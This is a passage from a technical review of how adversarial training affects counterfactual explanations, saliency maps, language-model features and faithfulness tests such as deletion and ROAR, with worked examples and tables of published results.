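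They trained seven networks on each of three datasets: Adult and two sets of credit records. One network had ordinary training, four had PGD training with budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and two had adaptive training, each with a different method. For each network, they used SCFE, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres to search for counterfactuals for 1,000 test inputs with the unfavourable prediction. The counterfactuals required smaller changes to the input after either kind of adaptive training than after training with a fixed budget. With MMA, one of the adaptive methods, the changes were hardly larger than with ordinary training, and about as many counterfactuals changed no feature by more than 0.05.

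However, within its training budget, fixed-budget training lowered the attack's success rate more than MMA did, but its advantage shrank quickly at larger budgets. Of the two adaptive methods, MMA kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training, while instance-adaptive training lowered it on Adult and one of the credit datasets by about as much as fixed-budget training with a budget between 0.05 and 0.1.

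Hardy and colleagues find it surprising that MMA improves robustness while making recourse almost no harder. One possible explanation is that the attack's success rate covers all test inputs, but recourse matters only for people who get the unfavourable decision. Training could make favourable decisions harder to overturn without moving the boundary further from the people who were refused. Reporting the success rate separately for each predicted class would test this.

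### Plausibility on images and tabular data

In the TU Delft bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Appachi Senthilkumar (2024) measured whether adversarial training makes counterfactuals look more like the target class. The experiment used small networks trained on MNIST and on California Housing, a dataset with eight features and, in this experiment, two classes. For each dataset, one network was trained normally and three were trained with PGD, at perturbation budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

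The counterfactual search gave a small weight to a distance penalty and a larger weight to a term that favours inputs typical of what the network has learned about the target class. Implausibility was the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest neighbours in the real target class, measured with structural similarity for images and Euclidean distance for the housing data. The search stopped either when the target class's probability passed 0.5, which is just across the decision boundary, or when the gradient had almost vanished, which was usually further into the class. The figures are averages over five samples of 100 inputs.

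| Data and training budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 0.2 | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility further in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
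| Housing, 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, adversarial training made counterfactuals more plausible at both stopping points, and a small training budget gave most of the gain. At the stopping point further into the target class, a training budget of 0.05 lowered implausibility by 33%, and a budget of 0.3 lowered it by 43%. But PGD attacks with a budget of 0.2 succeeded on almost every image against the network trained at 0.05. A network can therefore give more plausible counterfactuals and still be easy to attack at larger budgets.

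On the housing data, adversarial training lowered the implausibility of counterfactuals at the boundary by 17% to 29%, but raised it by 12% to 22% further past the boundary. Appachi Senthilkumar suggests that training moved the region the network finds most typical of a class away from the real data. Accuracy also fell, by nearly nine points at the largest budget, which fits this explanation. Someone who receives the first counterfactual across the boundary would get a more plausible one than without adversarial training, but a search that continues to a more confident prediction would return a less plausible one.

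Hardy and colleagues argue that adversarial training can instead move counterfactuals further from the target class, even those that only just cross the boundary. If training makes every approved applicant ε-robust, such a counterfactual must lie at least about ε from the nearest approved applicant. In their experiments with Growing Spheres, counterfactuals from fixed-budget networks were indeed further from the target class than those from adaptively trained networks. The thesis used a different search, and Growing Spheres has no term that draws counterfactuals towards typical members of the class, so part of the thesis's improvement may depend on having such a term.

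Altmeyer and colleagues train networks directly for plausible counterfactuals. During training, they run a counterfactual search from some of the inputs and use the intermediate points as adversarial examples. They also penalise differences between the finished counterfactuals and real examples of the target class. Implausibility fell by 90% in the best case, and robustness improved. When some features, such as age, could not be changed, valid counterfactuals required changes that were 19% smaller on average. The method makes the network less sensitive to those features, so recourse doesn't have to require larger changes when robustness increases. However, the adversarial examples are only one part of the method.

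### How failed searches bias the averages

When a search finds no counterfactual, there is no distance or plausibility to measure. Averaging only over successful searches therefore causes the same problem as leaving out empty formal explanations. The table shows five invented applicants and a search that stops at a distance of 0.5. In this example, adversarial training doubles each applicant's distance to the nearest counterfactual but doesn't change how implausible that counterfactual is.

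| Applicant | Distance before | Distance after | Implausibility before and after | Found after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.6 | No |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.8 | No |
| E | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.9 | No |

Validity falls from 100% to 40%. The average distance of the successful counterfactuals rises only from 0.29 to 0.30, although the true average has doubled to 0.58. Their average implausibility falls from 1.5 to 1.1, which looks like a 27% improvement, but no counterfactual has become more plausible. If more distant counterfactuals were more plausible, the bias in average implausibility would be in the opposite direction.

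Dividing by the whole test set doesn't solve the problem, because each failed search still needs a value. Counting failures as zero gives an average distance of 0.12, which wrongly suggests that training made recourse easier. Counting them as 0.5, the search limit, gives 0.42, which is a lower bound on the true average if the search never misses a counterfactual within that limit. Krishna and colleagues' formula for cost divides by the whole test set but doesn't specify how to count failures. They report cost differences for models trained at 0.3, where average validity was zero. Either those searches had a looser limit, or the averages include changes that didn't produce the desired decision.

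The paired comparison suggested earlier for formal explanations would use only A and B. It would correctly show that their average distance doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 and that their plausibility did not change. Because it leaves out C, D and E, the fall in validity has to be reported with it.

The thesis's plausibility figures are less prone to this bias, because its search had no fixed budget and could take up to 1,000 steps to reach the second stopping point. But that stopping rule doesn't check the prediction, so some of the averaged points may never have reached the target class.

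## How do saliency maps and learned features change after adversarial training?

Adversarial training visibly changes saliency maps. These maps depend on the input gradient, which is the slope of the network's output at the input, whereas a counterfactual search depends on where the decision boundary lies. An ordinary image classifier's input gradient usually looks like noise over the whole picture. After adversarial training, the gradient is close to zero at most pixels and larger on the object's outline and distinctive parts. The formula for the map is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the network.

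Tsipras and colleagues reported this in 2018 as an unexpected benefit of robustness. At the time, getting a similarly clear picture from an ordinary network required averaging many gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input image, and multiplies the result by each pixel's change from the baseline. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhang and Zhu with showing in 2019 that adversarially trained networks also give sparser maps that follow shapes and contours. Two explanations have since emerged, one about the gradient's direction and one about its $\ell_1$ norm.

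### Alignment with the image

The first explanation dates from 2019. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a linear classifier with two classes that predicts the sign of w·x. Its gradient with respect to the input is w everywhere, and the $\ell_2$ distance from x to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

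where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They call the same quantity, with the gradient of any score f in place of w, the alignment of the image and its saliency map:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

For this classifier, distance and alignment are equal. The length of the image is fixed, so the boundary can move away from x only if the gradient turns towards x or its negative. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = (3, 4). With weights (4, −2), the distance is 4/4.47 = 0.89. With weights (1, 1), it is 7/1.41 = 4.95, almost the maximum of 5. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes neither distance, so making the classifier less sensitive to every pixel by the same factor doesn't improve its alignment.

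Real networks have bias terms, which weaken the link. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference between the predicted class and its closest rival. In a ReLU network, this difference equals $g\cdot x + \beta$, where β collects the contributions of the biases. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, and

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \frac{|g\cdot x|}{\|g\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

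The first term is the alignment for the logit difference. If the second term is large, the decision boundary can be far away even if the gradient looks nothing like the image. An ordinary saliency map adds another error because it shows only the gradient of the predicted class's logit and omits the gradient of the rival class's logit.

Etmann and colleagues tested this on 16 MNIST networks and on ImageNet networks with seven levels of robustness. They penalized the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training; this also makes networks harder to attack. On ImageNet, the median alignment over 1,000 images rose steadily with the median distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off as the bias term became more important in the most robust networks.

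The relation was much weaker for individual images, and on ImageNet an image's alignment had no visible correlation with its distance from the boundary. The inner product of image and gradient was positive about as often as negative. Alignment uses only its absolute value, so the rising median reflects a wider spread of inner products on both sides of zero. Alignment may explain why robust networks tend to have clearer maps, but a well-aligned map doesn't show that a particular photograph is hard to attack.

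Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how clear people find a saliency map. Black MNIST pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to the inner product, even when the network relies on their being black. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment.

### An implicit penalty on the gradient

The second explanation concerns the shape of the perturbation budget. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

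$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the FGSM step raises this approximation the most. Every term in the sum is then ε times an absolute value, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

To first order, training on the attacked inputs therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. In general, the penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The dual norm measures the most that a change of size 1 can raise a linear function. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and the dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself.

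An $\ell_1$ penalty favours gradients concentrated in a few entries. Suppose the average members of two classes differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.9 in another, and a linear classifier must separate their scores by 1. Its weights then satisfy $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 = 1$. The solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is (1, 0), which ignores the second feature even though it is almost as informative. The solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is about (0.55, 0.50), which uses both.

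Training can also reduce the penalty without making the map any sparser. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and f is the correct logit minus the other one. The network can shrink this by scaling down every entry of $\nabla_x f$, or by becoming so confident that $1-p_y$ is nearly zero, as in the earlier cases of gradient masking. The first-order argument therefore shows that sparse gradients are cheap under $\ell_\infty$ training, without proving that training will find them.

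### The theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues gave a more rigorous version for two classes and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They analyse the objective

$$\hat R_n(f) + \varepsilon_n \widehat{TV}_n(f) + \lambda_n W(\theta)$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on n training examples and W is the usual penalty on large weights. The middle term, a total variation, measures how far an attack within the budget $\varepsilon_n$ can push the output towards the wrong class, divided by $\varepsilon_n$ and averaged over the examples. The theorem needs the following conditions:

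- The number of examples n and the number of hidden units $m_n$ grow without limit, while $\varepsilon_n$ and $\lambda_n$ shrink to zero.
- The budget shrinks slowly enough that $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\varepsilon_n\sqrt{n})$ and $1/(\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n})$ also go to zero.
- The ratio $\lambda_n/\varepsilon_n$ approaches a positive, finite number a.
- The loss changes at a bounded rate, and outputs that strongly favour one class everywhere are clearly worse than the best possible.
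- The inputs fill a bounded region, with a continuous density for each class and a positive total density.
- Some function that such networks can represent, if necessary with infinitely many units, attains the lowest expected loss.

Setting $m_n = n$ and $\varepsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$ satisfies the first three. If training also finds the minimum of the objective, or comes close enough, then with probability one a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

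$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx + a\,[f]_B$$

among all the functions with the lowest expected loss. Here p is the density of the inputs, and $[f]_B$, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight penalty with which a network of any width can represent f. With a different budget norm, the dual norm replaces $\ell_1$.

So in the limit, the gradient penalty only affects which classifier is selected from those with the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the network's output, so at most one function attains the lowest expected loss, and the limit would be the same without the adversarial term. With the loss |f(x) − y|, where y is 0 or 1, several functions can attain it, because every output between 0 and 1 is equally good at inputs where both classes are equally likely.

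The objective also matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy. Most practical networks are deeper and are trained with cross-entropy and a fixed budget, so the evidence for them comes from the first-order argument and experiments.

### Sparsity and the training budget

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and five random seeds per budget, and also tested pretrained ImageNet networks. Training with a small budget was enough to change the saliency maps. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, but the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients clearly fell and the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold rose.

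Neither measure proves greater sparsity, because halving every entry of a gradient also halves its $\ell_1$ norm and moves more entries below the threshold. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient g with d entries, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

which is 0 when all the entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Rescaling g doesn't change it. The weights (1, 0) in the earlier example score 1, and the weights (0.55, 0.50) score less than 0.01.

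Hoyer sparsity rose with the $\ell_\infty$ training budget on both datasets. It did not rise after $\ell_2$ training, and fell slightly at larger budgets. Yet $\ell_2$ training also made the networks more robust and lowered the $\ell_1$ norm of their gradients. Robustness alone would not produce this difference between the two norms, so this is good evidence for the second explanation. Stronger weight penalties had almost no effect.

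For a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the theorem's objective. The gradients are only approximately sparse. On ImageNet, most entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

Adversarial training can also produce clearer saliency maps for classes that aren't in the picture. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues also computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". Like the map for the correct class, these maps were noisy after ordinary training and sparser and more structured after adversarial training.

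Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* that more adversarial training doesn't always improve saliency maps. They trained ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 9. A budget of 4, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

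Gradient maps became clearer as the budget grew, usually looked best between 3 and 5, and were very noisy from about 8. On one image, the map mainly highlighted hairs at a budget of 1 and the lesion at larger budgets. A budget of 4 gave clear maps for three of the images shown and a noisy one for a fourth.

The best budget also depended on the saliency method. Occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the drop in the predicted probability, located the lesions well at 4.5 but not at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, looked best at 1.5. Some of these apparent best budgets may be due to chance, because Margeloiu and colleagues judged all the maps by eye, and networks that differed only in random seed produced noticeably different maps.

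The $\ell_1$ penalty can't directly explain these results, because the training used an $\ell_2$ budget. Alignment more plausibly explains the initial improvement, but it doesn't predict the return of noise. The small training set may have brought the noise back. In the linear problem that Clarysse and colleagues analysed, a large training budget with few examples made the classifier rely more on noise, but nobody has tested whether this happened with the lesions.

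After adversarial training, Margeloiu and colleagues retrained only the last three of the network's five groups of layers with ordinary training. This made the saliency maps less noisy and raised accuracy by three percentage points. They suggest that clear maps depend mainly on robust early layers.

### Adding feature-map smoothing

A sparse map can still change a lot when the input barely changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, illustrate why with a single-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. For two nearby inputs, the maps differ by at most

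$$\sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

so the map is stable if the slope of H changes slowly. Adversarial training makes the prediction stable across the ball, which doesn't guarantee that the slope is stable too.

Their remedy is to blur the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. If A is the output of an early layer, the added block computes

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

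where $G_\sigma$ blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter and the 1 × 1 convolution learns how to mix the blurred channels. Adding the original A keeps the fine detail available to later layers.

The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. Stability is measured by relative output stability (ROS), which is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits across nearby inputs with the same prediction, so lower is better. The table shows averages over 1,000 images that all three versions of the network classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and ImageNette contains ten easy ImageNet classes.

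| Data and map | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, with smoothing | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarial | ROS, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
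| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every row, but least on ImageNette, where the training budget was only 1/255 instead of 0.1. It also worsened ROS in every row. Smoothing recovered some of that loss and kept nearly all the sparsity, though ROS stayed worse than after ordinary training. (Another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR10, which would be slightly better than ordinary training.)

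Part of the rise in ROS may come from its formula. If adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small changes, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises. Sparse maps also have many scores near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative change. On a different test, which compares the visual structure of the maps for an image and a noisy copy, adversarial training improved stability and smoothing improved it further.

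The benefit of smoothing depends on where the block is placed and which filter it uses. On CIFAR10, the gradient map's ROS fell by only 0.01 when the block came after the first group of layers, and placing it later gave a worse ROS than no smoothing. On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian filter with a simple average lowered ROS to 2.52 for gradients and 5.03 for Integrated Gradients, both better than after ordinary training. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by four percentage points, after adversarial training had already reduced it from 96.3% to 70.8%.

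Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 with smoothing. The ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students compared maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% chose plain adversarial training and 15% the ordinary network. These ratings show which maps people find convincing, but they don't measure whether the maps are faithful.

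### Features inside a language model

Methods similar to saliency maps can score the features that a network computes internally instead of its input. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, applied one to GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. One copy was given further ordinary training on a billion tokens of web text. Others were trained adversarially on the same text, with ten steps of PGD used to perturb the vectors that represent the input tokens.

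A model's internal activations are hard to interpret directly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Elimadi trained a separate autoencoder for each of the two main models, using about 32 of 12,288 features to rebuild each token's vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder for the adversarially trained model rebuilt its activations with 2.65% less error.

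The main task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". To attribute the answer to features, Elimadi compared each prompt with a version that swapped the names. A feature's attribution is the change in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's score with respect to that feature.

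| Task and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, active features | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Indirect object, features for 90% of attribution | 343 | 276 |
| Greater-than, active features | 563 | 360 |
| Greater-than, features for 90% of attribution | 90 | 63 |

Both models were more than 99% accurate on the first task, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the drop from 343 features to 276. The drop also appeared with two other random seeds for the autoencoders. It came from the adversarially trained model having fewer active features. However, that model needed a slightly larger share of its active features to reach 90%, 23.1% compared with 21.3% for the other model.

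The results on the greater-than task are harder to interpret. The model has to complete a range of years with a later year than the first, and its score is the total probability it assigns to valid years minus the total it assigns to invalid ones. Adversarial training lowered this score from 0.671 to 0.442, so the model may use fewer features partly because it does the task less well.

Milder training affected the features less than it affected robustness. Of Elimadi's models that passed a check for gradient masking, the two least robust achieved about 90% of the strongest model's reduction in the loss caused by attacks, but only 55% of its reduction in active features on the indirect-object task.

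Having fewer features doesn't necessarily make the computation simpler. To test this, Elimadi looked for each model's circuit, a subset of the 32,491 connections between its components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on the indirect-object task. The method ranks the connections by estimated importance, keeps the top ones, and replaces the signals on the rest with those from the swapped prompt. The table shows how many connections each model needed to recover a given share of its full score.

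| Share of score recovered | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit only at the two strictest thresholds, 90% and 95%. The same pattern appeared at these thresholds in all four adversarially trained models that passed the masking check, and in another pair of models trained on different web text.

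The size of the advantage is less certain because the curves are nearly flat around these thresholds. With 1,000 connections, the ordinary model recovered 87% of its score and the adversarially trained one 91%. This four-point gap produces a fourfold difference in circuit size at the 90% threshold. The adversarially trained model reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit must stay above 95% as more connections are added, that model needs 8,000, and its advantage at that threshold shrinks from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi measured each curve once, on 200 prompts, and didn't estimate how much it would vary with other prompts or training runs.

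## Do better scores mean that the explanation method became more reliable?

A better score doesn't by itself mean that the explanation method became more reliable, because the score also depends on the network and the test. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) write the score as μ(f, g), where f is the network, g is the explanation method and μ is the test. Most research on explanations keeps f fixed and looks for a better g, whereas adversarial training changes f. If the gradient map scores higher after adversarial training, the method still describes the ordinarily trained network no better than before.

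### One exact method, two scores

Two linear models with the same weights as the earlier classifiers show the problem. Model A has weights (3, 2, 1), the more robust model B has weights (2, 1, 0.5), and the input is (1, 1, 1). A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so the gradient map is exactly right for both. A simple test sets the top-ranked feature to zero and measures how much of the features' summed contribution disappears.

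| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed contribution of the features | 6 | 3.5 |
| Amount lost when the top feature goes | 3 | 2 |
| Share lost | 50% | 57% |
| Average share lost with a random feature | 33% | 33% |
| Largest share that deleting one feature could remove | 50% | 57% |

The gradient scores better on B if the test uses shares and better on A if it uses amounts. Neither difference is caused by the method. Subtracting the score of a random ranking, a common correction, still leaves 17 points for A and 24 for B. Dividing by the largest possible share gives 100% for both, but the largest possible share is usually unknown for a deep network, because finding it means trying a huge number of pixel combinations. A flawed method that ranked B's features in the order 1, 3, 2 would also remove 57% at the first step, which is more than the exact method removes on A.

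The replacement value matters too. Suppose the test sets a deleted feature to its average in the data, which is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. Deleting feature 1 from model A now removes 1.5 of 4.5, or 33%, while deleting feature 2 removes 44%. The gradient appears to have put the wrong feature first, although neither the gradient nor the model has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such choices, including the reference input and how a feature's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey want papers to report these choices along with the attribution.

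### Deletion tests

For an image classifier, a deletion test runs as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fixed value, such as black or the average colour.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the original class, or the accuracy over many images.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels and compute the area under the resulting curve.

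A small area is good because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts from an image without the pixels and adds the top-ranked ones first, so a large area is good in that test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses both tests, along with a second pair that removes either the most or the least important regions and tracks accuracy. For each pair, it reports the difference between the two areas as a measure of faithfulness. It compares the methods separately on each image network, so differences between methods within a comparison can't come from the network.

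The main objection to deletion is that a half-blank image is unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images. The original network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar, yet a similar fall in a deletion test would have counted in a saliency method's favor.

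This problem also affects comparisons before and after adversarial training. The training covers changes up to the perturbation budget, but blanking a bright pixel can change it by its full range. The two networks may therefore react differently to unfamiliar images, and their deletion curves would then differ even if their maps were equally good.

### Retraining on the masked images

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR.

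1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in all of them with the average colour, using a fixed share such as 30%.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over several training runs.
5. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with those of a random ranking.

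If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the map's top-ranked pixels carry information about the class. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. For ordinary networks, they found that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of the image, did much better.

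Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the network that takes the test is no longer the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. Their own artificial example shows why this can fail. It has 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{z}{10}\,a + \eta\,d + \text{small noise}$$

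where the label is the sign of z, and η is a random disturbance. The vector a is non-zero for only four features, so only those four carry the label, while the disturbance affects all 16.

One experiment used the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve uninformative features first. Deleting features from the fitted model in that order quickly lowered its accuracy, so the deletion test rewarded a bad ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. Retraining is clearly the better test of which features carry the label, but it can miss features that the original model depended on. A least-squares model generally gives some weight to the twelve uninformative features because they help it cancel the disturbance. Deleting them upsets that cancellation, whereas a retrained model learns to cancel the disturbance using the four features that remain.

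Deletion measures how a given network responds to images that may be unlike any it was trained on, whereas ROAR measures how much information the selected pixels hold for a new network. Because faithfulness concerns the original network, ROAR gives only indirect evidence of it.

ROAR also tends to favour smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone brought one method's ROAR result close to those of the two leading methods. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a newly trained network can infer scattered missing pixels but not a solid missing region. Adversarial training changes how sparse and smooth a gradient map is, so it can also change a ROAR score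 through this bias.

### Scores that rise as accuracy falls

Kim and colleagues applied ROAR to small CIFAR10 networks that they had adversarially trained on PGD examples with a range of $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For each network, they computed two maps, the gradient of the loss and that gradient multiplied by the pixel values. They also used keep-and-retrain (KAR), which removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good map should leave the new network's accuracy high. Each score was the area over the ROAR curve, or under the KAR curve, minus the corresponding area for a random ranking.

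Scores rose with the training budget in every combination except the plain gradient under KAR after $\ell_2$ training. With the same exception, the networks with the highest scores had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images. Someone who chose a network by its explanation score alone would therefore tend to choose a less accurate classifier.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation. But both tests measure the accuracy of new networks, so the results support only the narrower claim that the gradients of adversarially trained networks select pixels with more information about the class. They don't directly show how much the adversarially trained network itself relies on those pixels.

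The type of budget also mattered. Networks trained with an $\ell_2$ budget lost less accuracy for a given ROAR score, while those trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget lost less for a given KAR score. Kim and colleagues suggest that $\ell_2$ training is better at emphasising important pixels and $\ell_\infty$ training at identifying unimportant ones. They also observe that the $\ell_2$ gradients are smoother, and ROAR tends to give smooth maps better scores, so this could explain part of the difference.

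One of their comparisons is between explanation methods. On the same networks, the gradient multiplied by the input scored higher than the plain gradient. They therefore warn that adversarial training doesn't remove the need for better explanation methods.

### Do gradients mark the useful pixels?

ROAR doesn't check whether the top-ranked pixels are more useful than the bottom-ranked ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

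$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

where k is a share of the pixels and both accuracies come from new networks trained on the masked images. A random ranking scores zero on average. If the top 10% of pixels give an accuracy of 60% and the bottom 10% give 70%, DiffROAR is −10 points, and the ranking is worse than random.

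For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, DiffROAR was negative whenever the masks kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Simpler ordinary networks scored about the same as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST and had positive scores on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Adversarially trained networks had clearly better scores on all four datasets. With 10% of the pixels kept, their advantage on SVHN was roughly 10 to 30 points. Their scores moved further from zero as the training budget grew.

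These tests still use new networks, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what part of each image determines its class. Each BlockMNIST image has a top and a bottom block. One of them, with equal probability, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

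Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too.

A simplified version of the data shows how robustness can stop the leakage. Each input has ten features. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five features classifies every input correctly, but the gradient of this sum is the same for all five, whichever of them holds the signal. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35 can also reverse the class, because changing all five features by 0.35 shifts the sum by 1.75.

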